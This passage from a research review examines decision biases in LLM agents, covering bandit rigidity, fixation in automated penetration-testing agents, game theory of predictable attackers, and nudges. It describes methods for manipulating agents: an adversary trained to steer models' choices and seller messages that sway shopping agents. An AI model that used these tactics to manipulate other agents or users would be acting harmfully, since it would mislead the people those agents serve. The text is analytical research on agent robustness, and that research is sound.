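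Schmied and colleagues then tested whether models repeat actions that appear often in the prompt. They generated histories of random choices and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when its rewards were low. The largest did so only 14 per cent of the time, though it remained greedy. The researchers suspect that this frequency bias comes from pretraining, which rewards models for continuing a text in the way it has been going. If so, a transcript full of failed database injections could make another attempt more likely, even if the agent has not judged that it will work. The result gives little support to this explanation for large models.

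The models also acted against their own reasoning. Schmied and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the written reasoning was correct, but even after correct reasoning the models chose the greedy action 64 per cent of the time. This bias is behavioural rather than cognitive. Further training on the rewards from such tasks made the models explore more. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the models in current attack agents, so the percentages may not apply to those agents.

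*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used an even simpler task with two options, X and Y. Versions of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each played 200 runs of 100 rounds in every condition. In one condition, both options gave a reward 25 per cent of the time. In the other, X gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent. The researchers repeated both conditions with four settings for how randomly the model picks each word.

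The models almost always started with X. When the options were equal and the sampling was least random, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3 per cent of their losses and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. In at least 90 per cent of runs, each model chose one option at least 80 times out of 100. This rigidity did not reduce their rewards, because any way of playing would have earned 25 per run on average, and they earned between 24.6 and 25.4.

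The rigidity was still a poor policy given what the players knew. A player who has seen X give a reward a quarter of the time and has hardly tried Y has good reason to test Y, which might give rewards much more often. The models were lucky that it didn't. An experimenter would have missed the mistake by looking only at rewards, and might have overestimated how much reward the models lost by looking only at switching.

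The models did well when the options were unequal. Their best totals were between 72.7 and 74.2 rewards, compared with an expected 75 for always choosing X. But X was the better option in every run, so their habit of starting with X helped them. Wang and colleagues would have learned more about how much rigidity reduces rewards if they had made Y the better option in half the runs. In those runs, a player who stuck to X would earn 25 rewards on average instead of 75.

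They also fitted a learning model to the choices. After each round, the estimated value V of the chosen option moves part of the way towards the reward r:

V ← V + A(r − V).

The player then chooses Y with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−τ[V(Y) − V(X)])), where a larger τ means the player follows the estimates more strictly. Wang and colleagues found a low learning rate A, between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal options, and a τ almost exactly at 5, the upper limit they had set. They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

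The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. If a reward counts as 1, a player with a τ of 5 who values X at 0.25 and Y at 0 chooses X only 78 per cent of the time. Models that switched after only 3 per cent of their losses were far more rigid than that. The formula seems to lack a term for the tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome. Wang and colleagues suggest adding one in future work and concede that the estimates at the limit may come from an unsuitable formula.

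Making sampling more random did not produce good exploration. At the most random setting, with unequal options, Gemini switched after half its losses but also after a third of its wins, and its total fell from 74 to 50. Useful exploration tries options the player knows little about, whereas Gemini's switching was closer to random.

Wang and colleagues limited every answer to a single token, so the models could not reason in writing first. Since written reasoning more than doubled the number of options that the larger Gemma models tried, an agent that reasons before each command may well be less rigid than these results suggest.

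### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and it is a mistake when the past spending does not affect future returns. An attacker who continued down a failing path because of the effort already spent would make the same mistake.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested for escalation of commitment in 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025. In the first of four studies, the model played a finance executive at a company with two divisions. In half the trials, the model chose which division would receive $10 million, and in the other half a predecessor had already chosen. The model then learned how that division had done over the following five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

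The model gave the division it had originally chosen an average of $14.41 million after good results and $4.65 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had chosen the failing division, the model gave it slightly more, $5.18 million. This is the opposite of escalation, since being responsible for the bad decision made the model give the division less money.

In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had already made the first investment. In 500 trials, it never endorsed a plan to put more money into a failing division. But it also endorsed only 12.6 per cent of plans to move the money out of one, so the first result may partly reflect a tendency to disagree with the vice-president.

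In the third study, two copies of the model discussed the decision, always after bad results. When one copy decided and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2 per cent). When they decided as equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 (99.2 per cent). This difference matters for attack systems in which several agents confer. But the published table contains an error. It gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the average share of money that one division received in the two conditions, and 0.487 as the average over both, which is impossible for two groups of nearly equal size. The escalation counts reproduce the published test statistic, so the error is probably in the money column. The experiment still needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

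The last study's result supports escalation most directly. The model played a vice-president who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. The character's stock options and reputation depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. He may have gained personally by supporting the division, so the choice could be reasonable for him even if it was bad for the company. Barkett and colleagues introduced all these pressures at once and ran no version without them, so the result can't be attributed to past investment.

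The evidence that o4-mini escalates because of its own past spending is therefore weak, and the first study suggests the opposite. An agent that repeats a failed attack for a long time is more likely doing so for another reason, such as greediness, a misread error or a misjudged chance of success.

### Commitment and fixation in security tests

Records of full penetration tests, which are authorised attacks to find a system's weaknesses, show persistence in a more realistic setting. In February 2026, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues) examined 200 failed attempts, 40 from each of five systems. Two researchers sorted the failures by cause and settled disagreements by discussion.

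They classed 42 per cent as execution failures, in which the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, made a syntax error or misread the output. The other 58 per cent were planning failures, in which the agent had adequate tools and used them badly:

| Planning failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | 16% |
| Poor balance between gathering information and attacking | 12% |
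| Failing to link the steps of an attack | 12% |

Planning failures were more common in longer tasks. They made up 79 per cent of the failures in a simulated company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, while most failures in web puzzles of one to three steps were execution failures.

Premature commitment was therefore a real but minority cause of failure, only slightly more common than the poor balance listed below it, which mostly meant gathering information without ever attacking. Both are easier to see once an attempt has failed, since an agent that commits early and succeeds looks decisive, and Deng and colleagues examined only failures. If agents committed early in 100 attempts and succeeded in 70, then explored first in another 100 and succeeded in 40, a third of the 90 failures would involve early commitment even though it was the better policy. A sample that included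 successes would show whether early commitment makes failure more or less likely.

Deng and colleagues think planning failures share a cause: agents can't estimate how difficult a path is while they are on it. Their system gives each path a difficulty score between 0 and 1, based on the estimated steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, the amount of text already in the prompt and the record of success on that path. It can drop a path after three attempts if the score is above 0.8, and it reconsiders dropped paths when it finds new credentials.

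This differs from a simple limit on failures. The record of success has a weight of only 0.2, while the strength of the evidence has 0.3. If the evidence for a path averages 0.8 on their scale, the highest possible score is

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76,

so the system never drops that path, however often the attack fails. Persistence on well-supported paths is thus part of the design. That may be wise if the evidence is right, but it would be expensive if the evidence were misleading.

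Deng and colleagues report that planning failures fell from 58 to 27 per cent when agents had difficulty estimates, while execution failures stayed the same. These percentages presumably refer to the original number of failures, because shares of the remaining failures would have to add up to 100 per cent, and the execution share would have risen as the planning share fell. The fall supports their diagnosis, although better estimates could help an agent whatever caused its earlier mistakes.

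*MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents kept attacking one branch after it had failed, for example by repeating login attempts. Others blamed a failure on the wrong cause and abandoned a path that would have worked. Li and colleagues built a competing system with a separate agent to review failures, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems handle failures badly.

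Their distinction affects the earlier calculation. If half of all tries fail because of the agent's own errors, two failures are weaker evidence against the path. The probability that the path is exploitable is then 0.42 instead of 0.33, and a properly executed third try would succeed with probability 0.126, which is better than the alternative at 0.10. An agent that can recognise its own errors should therefore persist, while one that can't fix them should leave even sooner than before, because its next try would succeed with probability only 0.063.

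In September 2026, *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman et al.) compared an older and a newer version of PentestGPT, a system for automated penetration testing. The older one ran on Kimi K2.5 and had a person enter its commands, while the newer one ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked by itself. Both attacked three practice machines. The newer system succeeded in every valid trial. The older one broke into the easiest machine in all five trials but got stuck on the other two after completing 7 to 9 of 14 steps.

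The researchers found fixation in all three of the stuck trials. They define it as varying an unsuccessful tactic without changing the broader approach, such as trying a new username or a new option for the same command. In one trial, the agent spent about six rounds on variations of one method for gaining higher privileges. In another, it found the file whose name was the password, mistook the file's contents for the password, and spent about ten rounds guessing logins. In each trial, the agent had useful evidence but did not act on it correctly.

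The login guesses show how fixation can follow from a mistaken belief. If the password had been in the file, it would have been reasonable to keep trying the login page for a while. But the agent did not question its belief that the password was there, even though ten rounds of failure should have cast doubt on it.

The newer system had a different problem. Lovelace and colleagues ran three exploratory trials on a harder machine, using Claude Opus 5, and all three reached the limit of 60 decisions without a break-in. The agent planned between 56 and 59 tasks in each trial, nearly all to list or test services. The final records contain no exploit attempts in two trials and four in the third, all unsuccessful. The agent never repeated a task with the same objective, but it kept planning narrower tasks on the same two parts of the machine.

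Six trials are too few to show that indecision has replaced fixation in newer agents, especially since the model, harness and target all changed at once. The newer harness breaks the work into small tasks and allows at most one new task per decision, which may have encouraged the subdividing. Lovelace and colleagues propose testing a cap on repeated effort that forces the agent to change its approach. The cap might have helped the older system, but the two trials with no exploitation tasks had no failing attack for it to interrupt.

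## What an opponent can gain from a predictable agent

A habit that merely wastes attempts on a fixed target can do far more harm when the defender learns the habit, because the defender can then protect whatever the agent is about to attack. Game theory provides a way to calculate the loss, and it shows that a sensible attacker may have good reason to avoid the most valuable target most of the time.

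### A game with two routes

Suppose an attacker can take route A, worth 2, or route B, worth 1. The defender can guard only one of them, and an attack on a guarded route gains nothing. Both sides choose at the same time, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Attacker's gain | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes A | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker takes B | 1 | 0 |

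An attacker who always takes the same route gets nothing from a defender who knows it. A mixed strategy does better. It gives each option a probability and leaves the choice to chance. If the attacker takes A with probability p, the average gain is 1 − p when the defender guards A and 2p when the defender guards B. A defender who knows p will hold the attacker to the smaller of these amounts, which is largest when they are equal:

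1 − p = 2p, so p = 1/3.

The attacker then gains 2/3 on average, whichever route the defender guards. If the defender guards A with probability q, taking A earns the attacker 2(1 − q) on average and taking B earns q. When q = 2/3, both routes earn the attacker 2/3, so no attacker can average more than that. Game theorists call this amount the minimax value, which is the most the attacker can guarantee and the least the defender can limit the attacker to.

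So the attacker should take A, the more valuable route, only one time in three, because the defender has more to lose there and guards it more often. If A were worth 9, the attacker should take it one time in ten.

With the best mixes, attacks on A succeed a third of the time and attacks on B two-thirds of the time, but the average gains are equal, at 2 × 1/3 for A and 1 × 2/3 for B. Someone who looked only at success rates would advise the attacker to give up A, and a defender who noticed the change would then guard only B.

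A player's exploitability is the minimax value minus what the player gets against an opponent who knows their strategy. If an attacker takes A 80 per cent of the time, a defender who knows this always guards A. The attacker then gains 0.2 on average, so their exploitability is 2/3 − 0.2, or about 0.47.

An exploitable strategy can still be the right one. If a careless defender guards each route half the time and never learns, always taking route A earns an attacker 1 on average, while the safe mix of routes earns 2/3. Anyone who calls predictable play a mistake therefore has to show that the opponent could have taken advantage of it.

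### Unequal payoffs and predictable sequences

A player's choices show a sign of being exploitable when the opponent would do better with one option than with another. Against an attacker who takes A 80 per cent of the time, the defender loses 0.2 on average by guarding A and 1.6 by guarding B. The attacker can't detect this problem from its own gains while the defender keeps to the best mix, because both routes still earn the attacker 2/3. If one route earned the attacker more than the other, the defender's mix would be exploitable and the attacker would not yet have taken full advantage of it.

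The other sign is a pattern in the order of choices. An attacker who repeats the cycle B, B, A takes A exactly one time in three, but a defender who spots the cycle can guard the right route every time. Weaker patterns also help the defender. Suppose the attacker never takes A twice in a row but takes it half the time after B, so it still takes A one time in three overall. After A, the defender guards B and the attacker gains nothing. After B, the defender guards A and the attacker gains 0.5 on average. Overall, the attacker averages 1/3, half of what it would gain by choosing routes in the same proportions but in random order.

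However, an agent can repeat a choice without following a pattern. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which ran 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors between six LLMs, checks whether a player repeats its last move, switches to the move that beats it or switches to the one that loses to it. With that study's payoffs, the best mix is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. A player who chooses at random in those proportions will repeat the last move three times in eight on average (1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16), so only a departure from that rate would help an opponent.

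### The tennis test

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, looked for both signs in professional tennis. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver guesses which and leans that way. A point is worth the same on either side, so in this game equal payoffs mean equal success rates. If the receiver leans each way as often as the theory requires, the server should win equally often on both sides.

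The study used video of ten tennis matches, nearly all from Grand Slam tournaments, and treated each combination of server and side of the court in a match as a separate game, which made 40 games. The difference in win rates between serving left and serving right was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only one game, when chance alone would produce about two. Over all the matches, servers won 64 per cent of points after serving left and 65 per cent after serving right.

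Some players served far more often in one direction. At Wimbledon in 1974, Stan Smith hit 66 of 76 first serves from one side of the court to the left. He won 68 per cent of those points and 70 per cent of the ten where he served right, so there is no sign that he favoured the left too much.

But the servers also changed direction more often than a random sequence would (p = 0.001), as people tend to do in laboratory experiments when they try to behave randomly. Walker and Wooders applied the same tests to an earlier experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs played a simple card game 105 times. Those players failed both tests by a much wider margin, which suggests that experience or high stakes bring people closer to the theory.

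Later studies disagree about how closely professionals follow the theory. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 tennis serves. Win rates in men's matches fitted the theory closely. In women's matches, they fitted it when the receiver ranked above the median but clearly did not when she ranked below it. Serve direction was partly predictable for both men and women, though less so for higher-ranked men.

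In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) included serves aimed at the receiver's body and analysed whole service games instead of separate points. They rejected equal win probabilities across serve directions for most of the elite players they studied. They calculated that choosing the best direction in every situation would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent.

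That figure assumes Djokovic would not adjust. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy, because it is predictable and receivers would eventually learn it. They attribute the errors mainly to servers' wrong beliefs about where they are strong, so the bias would be cognitive under this report's definitions. They also allow for "muscle memory", where a serve may work better or worse after another in the same direction. Muscle memory can make a predictable sequence part of good play, so it weakens the earlier evidence that switching too often is a mistake.

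### How language models play repeated games

Early tests of LLMs mostly used games in which both players can gain. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent betrayed it once in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other. It also did poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. People can solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 didn't follow an opponent who alternated.

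Being predictable helps a player in a coordination game such as the Battle of the Sexes, because the other player wants to match its choice. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated version of this game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Doing well in this game is weak evidence of how a model would do against an opponent who profits from guessing its next move.

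To avoid being predictable, a model has to be able to randomise. The software around an LLM already draws words at random, but this has little effect when the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 45 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate calls. All eight models they tested behaved roughly this way, choosing whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. For Gemini, even the most random sampling setting made almost no difference.

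When a model gave several answers in one call, the later answers compensated for the earlier ones, which improved the overall proportions but made the answers too regular. When the requested probability of a "1" was 15 per cent, ten answers usually contained exactly one "1", whereas random draws would often produce none, two or three. An opponent who saw the "1" early could be fairly sure that the rest would be "0".

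Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, separated the problem of choosing a good mix from that of carrying it out. The study tested six recent models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one version of the game, the prizes had these proportions, with Row's prize first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
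| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

A mixed-strategy equilibrium is a pair of mixes in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Here Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. If Row used any other mix, Column would prefer one side. Raising Row's largest prize doesn't change Row's equilibrium mix, because Column's prizes stay the same.

When the models reasoned before answering, they played Top as Row between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment, people played Top 96 per cent of the time. A Column player who knew that Row played Top 97 per cent of the time would always play Right, and Row would average 1.03 instead of the 1.875 expected in equilibrium.

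However, Top can be the better choice against an opponent who doesn't know this. GPT-6 Luna, playing as Column, chose Left 23.1 per cent of the time, nearly twice the equilibrium rate. Against that mix, Top earns 2.62 on average and Bottom earns 1.77. The prompt described a single game against a stranger, so Row's opponent had no chance to learn. Foster's result shows that the models' choices would be easy to exploit in repeated play, but not that Top was a mistake in the game they were given.

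Foster also found that an agent can split its choices evenly between two actions and still be completely predictable. In a version where Row had no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half the prompts, so each was chosen exactly half the time. An opponent who knew the order of the list could have predicted every choice.

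Without a tool, none of the six models reliably carried out a mix that Foster specified. Showing them their earlier choices was not enough to solve the problem, but giving them a tool that supplied random numbers largely solved it. Most models were still exploitable in the game, because the tool helps only if a model has chosen a good mix and decides to use the tool. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) likewise found that models' ability to recognise when they should randomise was "neither consistent nor robust".

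In simple games, a suitable prompt can make a model hard to exploit without the help of a tool. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string first and derive its move from it. In 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns, the model's average score stayed near zero, the expected score for uniformly random play.

Attack agents can usually run code, so they can produce random numbers. They would still have to work out the right proportions, which depend on values and defences they seldom know. Foster points out that an opponent can learn the habits of a widely available model from one copy and use them against the others.

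### Training an adversary to steer a chooser

In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan published a general method for finding such habits and using them, which they tested on people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers record the chooser's decisions and rewards in an ordinary version of a task.
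2. They train a neural network, the learner model, to predict the next decision from what has happened so far.
3. They train a second program, the adversary, by letting it play many games against the learner model. It earns a reward whenever the learner model does what the adversary wants.
4. The adversary then plays against the real chooser, while the learner model follows the game and supplies an estimate of what the chooser will do next.

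Practising on the learner model means that the adversary doesn't need thousands of games against the real chooser.

In one task, the models chose between two planets 100 times in search of gold. The adversary tried to get them to choose planet X. It decided when each planet would have gold, but had to give each planet exactly 25 rewards.

| Model | Chose X before | Chose X with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
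| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The adversary rewarded planet X early until the chooser settled on it. The adversary then used up planet Y's rewards on rounds when the learner model predicted that the chooser would pick X, so the chooser never saw them. GPT-3.5 was harder to steer because it went back to exploring when the rewards from X ran out. The other three models rarely did, much like the rigid models in the ordinary bandit tasks.

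Steering the models in this way need not have reduced their rewards. A player who always chooses X collects all 25 of its rewards, which is also the average result of choosing at random when each planet gives a reward 25 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that an adversary can control the models' choices, but not that this control reduces their rewards.

The second task measured losses more directly. In each of ten rounds, the model received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, earned 377 units against GPT-3.5, compared with 273 against people in the original study. Against Gemini 1.5 it earned 205, and Gemini ended with 224, slightly more than the 200 it would have had by investing nothing.

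GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that this adversary ended up with less than they did. But they were just as cautious with a second adversary, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to share the earnings equally. Both sides then earned less than they could have. These two models had been easy to steer in the planet task, so vulnerability in one task doesn't predict vulnerability in another.

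All four models are now old, and the adversary had unusual powers. It controlled every reward, and Zhang and colleagues trained it separately for each model on records of that model's play. A network defender controls some of what an attacker sees but can't decide which attacks on real software will work. It's also unclear how much the adversary's training adds. Since three of the models settled early on an option that had been rewarded, a simple rule of rewarding X in the first few rounds might have steered them almost as well.

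### Four nudges in a choice of baskets

A nudge influences a choice by changing how the options are presented, without removing any. In June 2026, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues) reported that LLM agents responded far more strongly to nudges than people did. The figures below come from an earlier version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025). It tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which newer models have since replaced.

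The agent saw a table of baskets containing different numbers of prizes, with each kind of prize worth a stated number of points. The prize counts were hidden, and the agent usually gave up 2 points to uncover each one. Its aim was to choose a valuable basket without giving up too many points. People had already done the same task, so the researchers could compare the agent's results with theirs.

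The first nudge offered one basket as a default, which the agent could accept or decline. People chose that basket 51 per cent of the time without the nudge and 88 per cent with it. With the nudge, the models chose it between 89 and 100 per cent of the time, and two of them did not differ significantly from people.

The second was a suggestion to consider a particular basket, along with one of its numbers. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 37 per cent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 per cent, the clearest difference between people and models. When it came after the agent had chosen, people took it 34 per cent of the time. Most models took it more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini took it only 13 and 15 per cent of the time.

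The third nudge made it cheaper to uncover the numbers for one kind of prize. People started with that prize 81 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent without the nudge. Three models exceeded 81 per cent, with Gemini 1.5 Pro reaching 98 per cent, while most of the others stayed below it. People held back more than the models did when the cheaper numbers were for an unimportant prize.

The fourth nudge uncovered six numbers at the start, including three selected as most useful using a resource-rational model of human choice. People earned an average of 174.5 points, compared with 162.7 when all six numbers were random. Some AI models also earned more, and o3-mini reached 180.2.

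These results don't all show poor judgement. The researchers chose the basket with the most prizes in total as the default, so it was usually a good choice, and accepting it required no searching. Models that accepted it earned 176 to 180 points, compared with 175 for people. Without the default, the models had earned between 143 and 163.

For the early suggestions, however, the researchers had picked the basket at random. People earned 172 points in those rounds, while every model earned less than 159. GPT-4o had earned 171 without any suggestion. Readiness to accept a recommendation, which had raised the models' scores in the other experiment, lowered them in this one.

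The 2026 paper adds that newer reasoning models can come closer to people's sensitivity, but only in some configurations and with a lot of computation. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which tested agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, also found that reasoning does not always help. Preselecting a product raised how often agents chose it from about 50 per cent to 92 per cent without reasoning and to 86 per cent with extensive reasoning. For nudges based on social influence, more reasoning made the agents more susceptible. This may be because a claim about what other people chose can serve as a reason, so an agent that looks for reasons gives it more weight.

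### Shopping agents

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in a simulated online shop in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. In more than 80,000 trials, agents running on 17 models chose between two similar products to put in the basket. The researchers varied the order of the products and added short messages, such as a claim that an item was a best seller. Thirty people each made the same kind of choice 50 times.

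The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product. In the last column, both products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | With message | With message, otherwise matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 | +55.8 |
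| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | – |

Cherep and colleagues call the agents "strongly biased choosers". The results for GPT-4.1 Nano support this, since it nearly always took the product it saw first and ignored price and rating. But responding to ratings more strongly than people do is not in itself a bias.

Suppose the higher-rated of two products is the better one for the user 55 per cent of the time, and nothing else distinguishes them. An agent that always follows the rating makes the better choice 55 per cent of the time. One that follows it as weakly as the people in the experiment, choosing the higher-rated product 52.5 per cent of the time, makes the better choice only 50.25 per cent of the time (0.525 × 0.55 + 0.475 × 0.45). Always following a weak clue is therefore the best policy when there is no other clue. The human baseline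 shows how unusual the agents are, but it can't be used to determine what they should have chosen.

The messages are more concerning because a seller can write them at almost no cost. When the products were otherwise matched, adding a message moved GPT-4o's choices by 62 points. This need not harm the user if the products are equally good, but a seller could use the same message to promote a worse product. Before the researchers matched the products, a message moved GPT-4o's choices by 31 points, enough to win some sales for items with a lower rating or a higher price.

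### When following a suggestion is reasonable

Whether an agent should accept a default depends on who is likely to have set it and how well the agent could choose alone. Let h be the probability that the default is honest, G its value if it is honest, M its value if someone has manipulated it, and S what the agent would earn by searching for itself. The agent should accept when

hG + (1 − h)M > S.

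In the basket task, the honest default earned about 179.5 points. GPT-4o earned 162.7 by searching, so if a manipulated default would earn 120, it should accept the default when the probability that it is honest is above about 72 per cent. GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 by searching, so its threshold is about 39 per cent. Because an agent that does worse by searching has more reason to accept the default, a high acceptance rate alone can't show which agent is gullible.

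An agent that responds reasonably to this calculation should accept fewer defaults as the source's record gets worse. Researchers could test this by showing the agent the results of earlier defaults from two sources, one usually right and one usually wrong. If the agent accepted defaults from both sources equally often, even when declining was clearly worth more, its trust would be a bias.

The shopping experiments suggest that agents can adjust when told to. When the prompt said that the user distrusted expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When it said that the user valued them highly, the agents followed them nearly every time and largely ignored price and rating. An instruction can therefore protect a user against a known kind of cue, but it has to come from someone who already suspects manipulation.

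A learning opponent makes the problem harder because h can then depend on the agent's behaviour. If agents accept every default, manipulating defaults becomes more profitable and h falls. Checking some defaults at random makes manipulation riskier, provided the agent stops trusting any source it catches manipulating them. As with the two routes, the checks have to be hard to predict, since a manipulator who knows when they will happen can be honest then.

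## Whether AI biases parallel human ones

People and AI agents both tend to accept defaults and suggestions, though agents often do so more readily. This resemblance doesn't show that they do so for the same reason. Calling AI biases "parallel" to human ones can mean any of three claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

### The same error, the same response or the same cause

Suppose a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both lose time on a warm shelf above a radiator. In a cold room, the clock gains time because its pendulum contracts, but the watch loses time again because its crystal vibrates more slowly both above and below room temperature. Someone who had seen them only on the warm shelf might have guessed that both had the same fault.

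| Claim | What it means for a bias | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same error | Models and people depart from the right answer in the same direction | Both answer the same questions, judged by the same standard |
| Same response | What strengthens or weakens the error in people also does so in models | An experiment that makes the same change for both |
| Same cause | The same process produces the error in both | Interventions on the process that change the error as predicted |

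*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an error that GPT-4 shares with people. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules of this kind, in a pattern similar to people's. When GPT-4 judged the same event repeatedly, its estimates varied most for moderate probabilities, as people's do. This second similarity is weak evidence about the cause, because any noisy estimate has less room to vary near 0 or 1.

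Reasoning in words makes people worse at some tasks, such as recognising faces or learning which strings of letters follow a hidden grammar. Models that reasoned in writing before answering also did worse on these tasks. This shared response is stronger evidence of a parallel than a shared error, because many different processes can produce the same error, but fewer would react to the same change in the same way.

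A claim about causes must also specify the kind of cause. Ku and colleagues use three levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry them out. A person and a model might make the same error because they face the same problem, even if they use entirely different steps to solve it.

### How a bias test works

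Most tests, like the one by Huang and colleagues, pair a neutral control question with a treated version that adds something irrelevant. In one item from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), the model plays a marketing manager who decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The control version asks only for a percentage, while the treated version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent.

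When a test uses a low and a high anchor, the anchoring index measures how far the answers follow them:

anchoring index = (mean answer after high anchor − mean answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

If anchors of 20 and 80 produce mean answers of 42 and 57, the index is 15/60 = 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the mean answers differed by as much as the anchors did.

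Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, after a wheel of fortune had stopped at 10 or 65. The median answers were 25 and 45, so a 55-point difference between the wheel numbers went with a 20-point difference between the answers, an index of 0.36. People could easily see that the wheel's number was random. But a question that mentions 87 per cent could be a hint about what the company expects, and a manager might be right to give it some weight.

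Malberg and colleagues use a different score, which in most of their tests is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger answer. A move from 10 to 20 per cent scores 0.5, while a move from 80 to 90 scores 0.11. The scores run from −1 to 1, and positive values indicate a bias in the same direction as the human one. A score of 0.39 is not equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.39.

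### Two large test batteries

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, for the 30 testable biases that came up most often in management research. They wrote one test design per bias and combined it with 200 management scenarios in five variations each, which made 30,000 test cases. GPT-4o filled in the details. The researchers checked 300 cases by hand and found three with flaws.

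Each bias appeared in at least some models, and most average scores were in the same direction as the human bias, including 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. Two biases were strongly reversed. People tend to leave things as they are (status quo bias) and to keep losing investments while selling winning ones (the disposition effect), but on average the models preferred change in both cases. No people took the tests, so the results can be used to compare the direction of the models' errors with that of human errors, but not their size.

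The researchers found no clear relation between a model's size and its overall bias. But their overall measure averages the scores while ignoring their direction, so inconsistent answers also raise it. A program that chose at random scored 0.54, while the 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41. A model could therefore become both more consistent and more biased while its score stayed the same.

Model size did matter in *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models for eight biases. Its 220 scenarios, developed with psychologists, each had 25 variants written at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. Twenty models answered every prompt at four settings for random sampling and the other 25 at one setting, which produced 2,887,500 responses.

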